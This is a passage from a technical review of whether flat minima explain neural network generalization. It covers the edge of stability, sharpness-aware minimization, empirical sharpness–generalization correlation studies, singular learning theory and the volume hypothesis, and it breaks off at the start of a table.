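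If training uses every entry, this measure equals twice the sum of the squared entries of L and R, so the flattest solutions are also those with the smallest norm, as on the curve uv = 1. When training uses only some measurements, the flattest solutions instead minimize the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where D₁ and D₂ depend on how heavily the measurements cover each row and column. With random Gaussian measurements, both matrices are close to the identity, so the flattest solutions are close, but not generally equal, to those with the smallest nuclear norm.

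Ding and colleagues proved that these flattest solutions nevertheless recover the hidden matrix exactly, with high probability, once the number of measurements is on the order of the matrix's rank times its larger dimension. Recovery by minimizing the nuclear norm needs a number of the same order. They also proved exact recovery for several related problems, including two-layer networks whose activation function is the square. For matrix completion, they proved only approximate recovery, though their experiments suggest that recovery is exact there too.

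These theorems describe the flattest solutions, which training may not reach. In Razin and Cohen's 2×2 completion problem, the second row and second column each contain two of the three known entries. With the resulting D₁ and D₂, the weighted nuclear norm is proportional to √(x² + 8), where x is the missing entry. The flattest solution therefore has x = 0, but gradient flow sends |x| to infinity from half of all small random starts.

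### Many inputs: flat networks that fit noise

With more inputs, the stability limit restricts the function much less. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the one-input bound to two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, including networks that do not fit the data exactly. The bound applies to the sum over neurons, weighted by g, of the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight. This sum is at most 1/η − ½ plus a term that grows with the square root of the training loss.

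When the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, g behaves like (1 − t)^(d+2) for a neuron whose boundary lies at distance t from the center. At t = 0.9, this is 0.001 in one input dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. Such a neuron is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball, which contains few training examples, so it adds little to the Hessian even if its weights are very large. A high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many separate caps, so a network can use a different neuron with large weights for each small group of examples. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this neural shattering.

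As a result, learning is slow. They proved that the gap between training and test error at stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. In the worst case, it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks with small weights, the gap is known to shrink at least as fast as about n^(−1/4), whatever the number of inputs. At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many examples. For stable solutions with ten inputs, it can take more than 300,000 times as many, and with 20 inputs, about 30 billion times as many.

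In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 examples of a linear rule with ten inputs, adding noise of variance 1 to the targets. With a step size of η = 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance, because the network had fitted the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, the error was 0.055. Both the step size and the penalty changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Still, large steps and low sharpness did not prevent overfitting in the first run.

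The problem is worst when all the inputs have the same length, so that they lie on a sphere. A plane can then cut off any single example from all the others. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, used this to construct a network that fits any labels between −D and D on n distinct inputs, with at most n neurons and a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

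For 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003. Every network of this kind has a sharpness of at least 1 because of the derivative with respect to its output bias, so this network is nearly as flat as possible, even if it has memorized random labels.

The error depends strongly on how the inputs are arranged. In the same paper, with noise variance 1, identical training on inputs with 50 coordinates gave an error of 1.02 when the inputs lay on a sphere and 0.07 when they lay on 20 straight lines. On a line, a neuron's boundary is a single point, so isolating examples is much harder. For inputs spread over a few m-dimensional balls, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues proved a rate of about n^(−1/(2m+4)), which depends on m and not on the number of coordinates.

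### Convolutional networks

Standard preprocessing puts images near a sphere, so image data often come close to the bad case, but convolutional networks still generalize well on them. Liang, Singh and colleagues attribute this to locality in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026). Each neuron in a convolutional layer sees only a small patch of the input, so the weight g depends on all the patches in the training set rather than on whole images.

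When inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a patch of m coordinates usually has a small norm, so the patches cluster near the origin. A neuron that is active on a meaningful part of this cluster is therefore active on many patches, and the stability limit restricts its weights. For two-layer networks, Liang, Singh and colleagues proved a rate of n^(−1/6 + O(m/d)), where the O(m/d) term vanishes as the number of input coordinates d grows with m fixed. A fully connected network has no useful guarantee of this kind on the same data. Convolutional layers also share weights across patches, but this is not essential, because the paper proves an analogous result without weight sharing.

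Locality does not help if every example contains a patch that one neuron can isolate. A sparse network can again fit any labels with a sharpness barely above 1 if no patch is longer than 1 and each example with a nonzero label has a patch of length 1 that occurs nowhere else. Patches from natural images seem to be far from this case. Three directions account for 90% of the variance among 3×3 color patches from CIFAR-10, which have 27 numbers each, while whole images need more than 100.

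Liang, Singh and colleagues then trained two networks of equal width on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels, one fully connected and one convolutional with 3×3 patches, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.2. The sharpness of both settled around 2/η = 10, but the fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional one resisted it and had a much lower test error. This is strong evidence that sharpness alone does not determine test performance across architectures. However, the theory covers only two-layer networks, and in deeper networks the input patches to later layers change during training.

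### Flattest solutions that memorize

Some of the flattest possible solutions generalize badly. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a task in which every input number is 1 or −1 and the target is the product of the first two. They measured curvature by the Hessian trace and compared four kinds of two-layer ReLU network.

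The experiments used sharpness-aware minimization with one example per batch (1-SAM), which theory predicts will lower the trace. The training set had 100 examples, each with 30 input values.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Result of training with 1-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias | Yes | Generalizes |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Generalizes |
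| With bias | No | Fails to generalize |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Generalizes |

For a network without bias terms, every flattest solution has small weights, and its expected test error is at most about d/n for d inputs and n examples. With simplified batch normalization, which divides each neuron's output by its typical size over the training set, the proof requires a special training set. In the experiment with random examples, 1-SAM still found an interpretable solution, in which the four strongest neurons responded almost only to the first two inputs, in the four combinations ±x₁ ± x₂.

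Adding a bias to each hidden neuron changes the answer completely. At an exact fit, the trace is proportional to the average squared length of the output gradient. For an example x with target y, this squared length satisfies

|∇f(x)|² ≥ 2|y|√(|x|² + 1)

by the same inequality as before. The right side depends on the example alone, so any network that reaches it on every example is a flattest solution. A network can do this with one neuron per example. The inputs are corners of a cube, and with a bias, a neuron's boundary can cut off a single corner. Such a network outputs the right answer on each training example and 0 everywhere else. It is wrong on every unseen input, and there are about a billion of those when the inputs have 30 numbers.

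A network with only four active neurons, one for each sign combination of the first two inputs, reaches the same minimum trace and makes no errors, so low curvature can't distinguish the two networks.

Without a bias, a neuron's boundary must pass through the origin. A neuron that is active on one corner of the cube is therefore inactive on the opposite corner, so it is active on half the corners unless some lie on its boundary. This means it can't be active on only one example. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues found a similar effect for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where removing the hidden biases restores a rate of about n^(−1/4).

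When Wen and colleagues trained the network with biases, 1-SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalized much worse. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. Lowering the trace can therefore hurt generalization. The result held when they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function.

Layer normalization divides the hidden layer's output by its length, separately for each example. Wen and colleagues proved that the simplified version again has both kinds of flattest solution, one that memorizes and one that makes no errors. Reducing sharpness alone would therefore not favor either kind. Yet 1-SAM reached almost perfect test performance in the experiment, even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights so that it could not lower the trace by making them larger.

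Something other than the trace must have led training to the better solution, perhaps the starting weights or the path from them, but Wen and colleagues did not identify it. Their experiments are small and use one artificial task, but they are enough to refute the idea that sharpness-reducing algorithms succeed only where every flattest solution generalizes.

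## Does measured sharpness predict test performance?

Some flat networks memorize their training data, but ordinary training might rarely produce them. Researchers have therefore trained many networks and checked whether the flatter ones do better on test data.

### How the studies work

In a typical study, researchers train many networks on the same data with different settings, such as step size, batch size and depth. For each network, they measure sharpness on the training data and record the test error or the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance.

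Researchers then usually compute a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. It is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the larger test error or generalization gap, minus the share in which it does not, so it runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that the sharper network is worse in three quarters of the pairs.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared over 40 measures that might predict generalization, using more than 10,000 trained convolutional networks. The main set was 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings. The rest came from repeats and a second data set. Each run stopped at a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01, because even small differences in training loss can predict the gap between training and test performance.

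Sharpness measures best predicted the gap between training and test performance. One measures how far the weights can move, each in proportion to its own size, before the training error can exceed 10%. Its rank correlation with the gap was τ = 0.48, meaning the sharper network had the larger gap in about 74% of pairs. Several measures based on the size of the weights correlated with the gap in the wrong direction, including one built from the largest singular value of each layer, at τ = −0.54.

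### Sharpness or the setting behind it?

The large-batch experiments of Keskar and colleagues could not separate the effect of flatness from that of batch size. A correlation between flatness and test performance across step sizes has the same problem, because larger steps lead to flatter minima but may improve test results for some other reason.

Jiang and colleagues warn about this problem. They computed τ separately within groups of networks that differed in only one setting. They also ranked the networks in each group by the setting itself, ordering its values by how much practitioners expect them to help. The table compares the two rankings.

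| Setting that varies | τ, ranking by sharpness | τ, ranking by the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | 0.97 |

For step size, weight decay and batch size, sharpness predicted the gap about as well as the setting itself did. This could be because flatness improves generalization or because the setting changes both. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is more informative. More dropout almost always reduced the gap but barely reduced sharpness, so networks can improve a lot without becoming much flatter.

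Sharpness still carried some information of its own. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much it helps identify which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favorable case, it removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty.

A measure that predicts test performance well on average can still fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, and each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. According to *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022), earlier work had found that the link between the largest Hessian eigenvalue and generalization breaks down when training uses Adam instead of SGD.

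### Transformers and fine-tuning

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, repeated the test on larger and newer networks. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in the loss when each weight changes by at most a fixed fraction of its own size (0.2% for the image networks). Rescaling the layers does not affect this measure.

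They first measured 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained from scratch on ImageNet. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but their correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative.

They then compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger data set, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions were most accurate. On shifted test sets, such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, the flatter models did worse. This is probably because larger step sizes made the models flatter but also changed more of the pretrained features, which were more robust than those learned from ImageNet alone.

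The last group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed, so differences in training settings could not create a correlation. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one set of harder examples their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

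To see why the earlier correlation had disappeared, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks usually performed better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation τ between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation. In both kinds of network, sharpness correlated with the step size.

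They also used diagonal linear networks to show why no single measure may work. With suitably chosen scaling and input data, the average rise in the loss under small random changes is proportional to the sum of the absolute regression weights, while the worst-case rise depends only on the largest weight. The solution (2, 0) is therefore flatter than (1.5, 1.5) by the average-case measure but sharper by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure predicts test performance better when the true rule is sparse, and the worst-case measure does so when the rule spreads its weight evenly.

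### Larger neighborhoods and a second measure

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* tested whether sharpness predicts test performance better when combined with a measure of complexity, meaning the size or capacity of the learned model. For each of 12 combinations of network, data set and optimizer, the researchers trained 48 to 60 networks with different step sizes, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum. They kept the networks whose training loss was at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per combination, and measured the gap between test and training loss.

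Two of their sharpness measures, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian, describe the loss very close to the minimum. The other two describe it much farther away. One of these adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and records the average rise in the loss.

They paired each of these with four complexity measures, for 16 pairs in total. The most reliable measure was the function norm, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

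The table shows contradiction rates, the share of network pairs in which the network with the lower value on a measure had the larger gap. Guessing would give 50%. The combined rate counts only pairs in which one network was lower on both larger-scale sharpness and function norm. The last column, R², is the share of the variation in the gap that a weighted sum of these two measures explains.

| Network and data | Rescaled Hessian trace | Larger-scale sharpness | Function norm | Both | R² |
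|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 55% | 13% | 26% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 21% | 24% | 2.8% | 0.97 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46% | 6% | 11% | 1.7% | 0.95 |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 46% | 29% | 31% | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 85% | 27% | 12% | 9.4% | 0.82 |

The transformer was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the other networks with SGD.

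Curvature close to the minimum predicted about as well as guessing for most of these networks, and it was usually wrong for the transformer. Measuring over a larger neighborhood helped much more than switching between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. With function norm added, the two measures explained most of the variation in the gap, except in the WideResNet without batch normalization, where none of the 16 pairs worked well. In a pool of 309 CIFAR-10 networks covering four architectures and two optimizers, the contradiction rate stayed low at 6.6%, but R² fell to 0.32.

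The combined contradiction rates are misleadingly low because they leave out the pairs on which the two measures disagree. If two measures each rank 20% of pairs wrongly and their mistakes are independent, they will be wrong on only about 6% of the pairs on which they agree. The R² values do not have this problem, but they are for loss, not accuracy. Large outputs increase a classifier's cross-entropy loss on the examples it gets wrong, so function norm may partly predict overconfidence.

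These results give little support to the generalization claim, because that claim is about curvature at the minimum. Adding noise half the size of each weight moves the network far outside the region that the Hessian describes.

### Better networks that are sharper

Regularization can help a network generalize while making it sharper. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue of DenseNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Larger batches gave larger eigenvalues, as Keskar and colleagues' explanation predicts. But networks trained with explicit regularization tended to have larger eigenvalues than those without it, and they generalized better.

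*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* tested this by training each network from ten random starts. For each start, the researchers kept the initial weights and data order the same with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. The table gives the average test accuracy of ResNet18 and its Fisher-Rao norm, a sharpness measure built from products of weights and gradients.

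| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Sharpness | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Sharpness | TinyImageNet accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 0.03 | 53.0% | 0.29 | 50.3% | 0.48 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.11 | 55.6% | 0.40 | 53.7% | 0.43 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 69.7% | 3.59 | 50.8% | 25.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 70.5% | 4.18 | 52.0% | 25.2 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the plain networks were the flattest and the best networks were the sharpest. The best CIFAR-10 networks were also better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely) and more robust to corrupted images. But weight decay alone raised sharpness on both data sets without improving accuracy, and on TinyImageNet, SAM alone gave the highest accuracy of the four while lowering sharpness slightly.

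Much of this pattern could come from differences in how closely the networks fit their training data. The accuracies and gaps imply that the plain networks classified essentially all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly. The networks with augmentation and SAM reached about 98% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only about 69% on TinyImageNet. Under cross-entropy, a network can look flat because it is very confident about its training images. The experiment shows that low measured sharpness doesn't guarantee good test performance, but it doesn't show that sharpness helps among networks that fit equally well.

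The researchers offer another explanation, that sharpness reflects how precisely a network must draw the boundary between classes. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the networks were sharper when the circles were closer.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, relate sharpness to how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its input, rather than to test accuracy. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a network whose output responds weakly to changes in those weights also responds weakly to changes in the input. They proved that the Hessian trace and the sizes of the weights and inputs together give an upper bound on the average sensitivity to the input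 when the network fits its data exactly. A version of this sensitivity measure that covers every layer correlated positively with its own bound in the networks they tested, including transformers. Whether low sensitivity is desirable depends on whether small differences between inputs matter for the task.

### Which examples benefit at the edge of stability?

A limit on sharpness can help a network learn some examples and slow its progress on others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained fully connected networks to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent with squared error and step size η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they copied the run and halved the copy's step size. This doubled the copy's limit, so its sharpness could keep rising while the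 original run stayed at the edge of stability.

They tracked four groups of 50 training images and compared the runs at equal values of η times the number of steps.

| Group of images | Which run learned them faster? |
|---|---|
| Typical images with correct labels | Copy with halved step size |
| Images near the boundary between classes | Copy with halved step size |
| Images shifted far from their class average, with correct labels | Run at the edge of stability |
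| Typical images with wrong labels | Run at the edge of stability |

The groups differ because self-stabilization pushes training toward lower sharpness. This push speeds up learning on a group of examples if lowering the sharpness also lowers their loss. Kwag and colleagues estimated this from how closely the group's gradient aligned with the top Hessian eigenvector.

In the main experiment, the shifted images all moved in the same direction, along the difference between the class averages, and their combined gradient aligned closely with the top eigenvector. When each image moved the same distance in its own random direction, the alignment dropped sharply and most of the advantage disappeared. The advantage also depends on the gradient staying large. Under cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks once the network is confident about an image, so only the mislabeled images kept their advantage.

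The effect on test performance depended on the data. With cats and dogs, the images near the boundary lined up best with the top eigenvector, and the run at the edge of stability was more robust to deliberately altered test images near the boundary. When the researchers shifted the outliers farther, the outliers lined up best with the top eigenvector instead, and the copy with smaller steps became more robust. These robustness results come from a single random start, and all the experiments used small networks and full batches. They still suggest why holding sharpness down could help in one data set and hurt in another, since it may benefit mislabeled images as easily as useful ones.

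### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM tries to improve generalization by changing the objective. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it as a way to lower the loss and the sharpness together. Instead of L(θ), it minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters:

max L(θ + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ

At a minimum, this exceeds L(θ) by about ½ρ² times the sharpness. Finding the exact maximum would be expensive, so each step approximates it:

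1. Compute the gradient at θ and move a distance ρ uphill along it.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point.
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

SAM computes two gradients per step instead of one. In the running example, starting from (2, 1) with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the uphill move leads to (2.04, 1.09). SAM then applies the gradient from that point to the original parameters, moving them to (1.87, 0.75). The difference u² − v² falls from 3 to 2.92, compared with 2.97 after an ordinary step, so SAM moves slightly faster toward the flat minimum.

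SAM does improve accuracy on image data. In the ResNet18 comparison above, it added 7.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 2.2 points with it. The corresponding gains on CIFAR-100 were 2.6 and 0.8 points. A variant in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) beat standard SAM by 1.3 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.7 to 0.8 points on ImageNet.

These gains may not come from low sharpness. SAM changes every gradient during training, so it may affect which features a network learns as well as the curvature where it stops. In the ResNet18 comparison, SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but also increased the Fisher-Rao norm.

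In practice, SAM also usually computes the uphill move on a small part of the data, so it does not target the sharpness of the full training loss. In the experiments of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026), for example, each of eight processors moved the weights separately. SAM therefore favors weights at which the loss on each small group of examples is flat, which is a stricter condition than a flat average loss.

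*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even on convex losses, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists. It also constructs a convex problem on which SAM fits the training data but does badly on new data.

SAM can find a flat solution that does not generalize. Wen and colleagues saw this in small networks with biases. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports the same result in modular arithmetic tasks that show grokking, where a network first memorizes the training examples and learns the rule much later. Networks trained with SAM alone reached very flat solutions but kept memorizing. Those trained with weight decay learned the rule, with or without SAM. Adding SAM to a setup that already led to grokking made the network learn the rule sooner.

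### What this means for each setting

Among image networks, flatter minima most reliably predict better test performance when the networks are convolutional, share a training recipe, and differ mainly in step size or batch size. Even then, the step size or batch size might cause both the flatness and the better performance, and the link tends to weaken as researchers measure sharpness in smaller neighborhoods around the minimum. Flatness is an unreliable predictor across recipes, because augmentation and dropout improve test performance without making the minima correspondingly flatter.

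For transformers trained from scratch, curvature near the minimum predicts test performance poorly, and sharper minima sometimes perform better. Sharpness measured over a larger neighborhood is a better predictor in small vision transformers, though function norm alone was better still on CIFAR-100.

The claim that sharpness predicts test performance has the least support in fine-tuning. In the BERT comparison, sharpness had no useful correlation with test performance once differences in settings were removed, and flatter CLIP models did worse on distribution-shifted images. When the pretrained features are good, staying close to them seems to matter more than reaching a flat minimum.

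## Does SGD simply land in the largest basins?

Sharpness predicts test performance better when measured over a larger neighborhood, so the size of the low-loss region may matter more than the curvature at its lowest point. The volume hypothesis builds on this idea and holds that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of parameter space than those that generalize badly. If so, almost any method that fits the data would find a good solution, and SGD would not need a special preference for one.

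Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) gave early support to the idea that SGD simply lands in the largest basins. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, they trained a VGG13 image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that do not follow the gradient. All 13 generalized far better than a linear model, although their results differed. Cases where full-batch training matches SGD are also consistent with the idea. But all these methods move step by step from a starting point, so the starting point, rather than basin size, could explain the results.

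*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "volume" in this literature. Basin volume is the amount of parameter space around one minimum where the loss stays below a threshold. Total volume is the amount of parameter space occupied by all solutions with a given test accuracy. If one bad minimum has a basin of size 100 and 10,000 good minima each have a basin of size 1, the largest basin is bad, but a solution picked uniformly at random from all the basins is good 99% of the time.

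### Curvature does not determine volume

Near a minimum where every Hessian eigenvalue is positive, the region where the loss is within c of its minimum value is an ellipsoid. Its half-width along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is √(2c/λ), so its volume depends on the product of all the eigenvalues, while sharpness is only the largest eigenvalue. Two minima with eigenvalues (100, 100) and (100, 1) are equally sharp, but for the same c the region around the second has ten times the area.

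The Hessian gives even less information about volume when eigenvalues are zero. Suppose the loss in some direction is x⁴ at one minimum and x⁸ at another. Both have a second derivative of zero at x = 0, but the loss stays below 0.0001 up to |x| = 0.1 for x⁴ and up to |x| = 0.32 for x⁸. A box that is 3.16 times as wide in ten such directions has about 100,000 times the volume.

Small differences in width also multiply in large networks. A basin that is 1% wider in each of a million directions has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume.

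Volume can also be infinite, as it is for the low-loss strip around the curve uv = 1. Many researchers therefore measure each region by the probability that random starting weights fall in it, which is always finite.

### How volume shrinks near a minimum

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume V(c) of the region with loss below c shrinks as c goes to zero:

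V(c) ∝ cᵏ, up to a logarithmic factor

The coefficient k is ½ for a loss of x², ¼ for x⁴ and ⅛ for x⁸. If all N directions have positive curvature, k is N/2. When k is small, a lot of volume remains even at very low loss.

In the running example, k is ½ at every point of the curve uv = 1, since the loss rises in only one direction. The strip is about 2.1 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (3, 1/3), but both widths shrink in proportion to √c, so k does not reflect the difference in sharpness that matters for stability. If the target were 0 instead of 1, the minima would form the two axes, which cross at the origin. Near the origin, V(c) would shrink like √c·log(1/c), slightly more slowly than elsewhere on the axes. Such crossings are an example of the singularities that give the theory its name.

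Bayesian learning starts from a prior distribution over parameters and multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. The result is the posterior distribution. In a region whose lowest loss is L₀, settings with loss much more than 1/n above L₀ get little weight. The region's total weight is therefore about exp(−nL₀) times V(1/n), which is proportional to n⁻ᵏ. Taking minus the logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's free-energy formula:

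free energy ≈ nL₀ + k log n

The posterior favors the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one region has L₀ = 0.01 and k = 10, and another has L₀ = 0 and k = 30. The first fits slightly worse but has more volume at low loss. The posterior favors the first region below about 20,000 examples and the second above that number. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes this switch as a possible mechanism for sudden changes in what a Bayesian learner has learned. When two regions fit equally well, the posterior favors the one with the smaller k, which *Patterning* (2026) treats as a preference for simpler solutions.

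The theory also predicts a Bayesian learner's expected generalization error, which is k/n after n examples according to *Math for AI safety* (2026). A solution with k = 10 therefore has an expected error of 0.01 after 1,000 examples. The result is exact for Bayesian learning in the limit of many examples, but it does not apply directly to SGD.

When researchers train networks with SGD, they see the estimated coefficient jump at certain moments, as if training were moving between regions in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link between these stages and the theory conjectural, though experiments on small Bayesian models agree with the theory. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) leaves open whether singularities explain how SGD moves among near-minima, and its analysis requires a smoother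 loss than ReLU networks have.

### How close is SGD to random sampling?

When a model can fit its data exactly, sampling from the posterior is much like drawing random weights from the prior and keeping those that fit. Gradient descent on least squares gives exactly the distribution this procedure would if its starting weights come from the same prior. In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent changes the weights only along (1, 2), so from a standard normal start it ends at (1, 2) plus the part of the start perpendicular to (1, 2). Standard normal draws that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 have the same distribution.

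The match is only approximate when a model multiplies its parameters. In the running example, if we draw u and v from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs with uv very close to 1, about 9% of those pairs have sharpness above 4.47. If we instead run gradient flow from all the draws, about 6% of the runs end above that sharpness. SGD with label noise then drifts toward (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the share above 4.47 falls to zero.

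*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) found the same kind of difference in another solvable model. SGD ends up on a one-dimensional set of parameters, while the posterior gives some probability to every region. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite.

Comparing functions is less strict than comparing parameters, since many parameter settings compute the same function. Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trained networks on functions that map strings of bits to a single bit. They estimated how often two optimizers related to SGD found each function that fits the training data. These frequencies were close to the probabilities under random sampling of the parameters, though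 the paper also reports some signs that the two differ.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to a range of architectures and data sets. They concluded that the Bayesian probability of a function is the main factor in how often SGD finds it, and that batch size, step size and optimizer matter less. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. Pakman and colleagues object that this approximation does not directly apply to networks of ordinary size.

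SGD would be a Bayesian sampler if its gradient noise acted like heat at one particular constant temperature. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the probability of ending in a minimum would then be proportional to the posterior weight of the basin around it. But the noise in SGD doesn't have a constant temperature, and ordinary runs are too short to reach the long-run distribution.

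Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that SGD probably does not sample from the posterior, partly because the two distributions have different shapes inside a basin. Without noise, the spread of many runs along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt), where t is the training time. At t = 3, the runs are about 8,000 times as spread out in a direction with curvature 1 as in one with curvature 4, whereas samples from the posterior would be twice as spread out.

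They propose a weaker version of the hypothesis that is compatible with this. SGD may choose between basins in proportion to their volume, even if its distribution inside each basin is not Bayesian.

### Guessing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the volume hypothesis by training without gradients. Their method, Guess and Check, redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A classifier that answers at random fits 32 such examples with probability 2⁻³², about 1 in 4 billion, so the method is impractical for larger training sets.

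Guess and Check generalizes well from few examples if the correct function is common among random networks. Suppose the correct function comes up once in a million guesses. A function that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits 200 random examples with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a million guesses will almost never include one that fits all 200.

Chiang and colleagues reported that guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to SGD's, even though LeNet is large enough to fit the training examples and misclassify 10,000 test images. They compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights of each layer to a standard size. They note in slides for a talk that SGD would do much better if networks were not matched by loss, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. They also tried gradient-free search methods on larger training sets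 and found similar accuracy. These methods improve a network step by step, so the results are weak evidence about the volume of good solutions.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights explained the close match. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, much larger than usual. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies its examples correctly, the cross-entropy loss is small and the gradient nearly vanishes. SGD then stops making progress while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples.

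Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guessing barely changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change the class it predicts. Running SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images almost always improved test accuracy. The good solutions that SGD reaches are therefore rare among all solutions, at least at this sample size.

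They then varied the sizes of three networks (LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network), using up to 32 training examples from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10.

| Change to the network | Test accuracy of guessed networks | Test accuracy of SGD |
|---|---|---|
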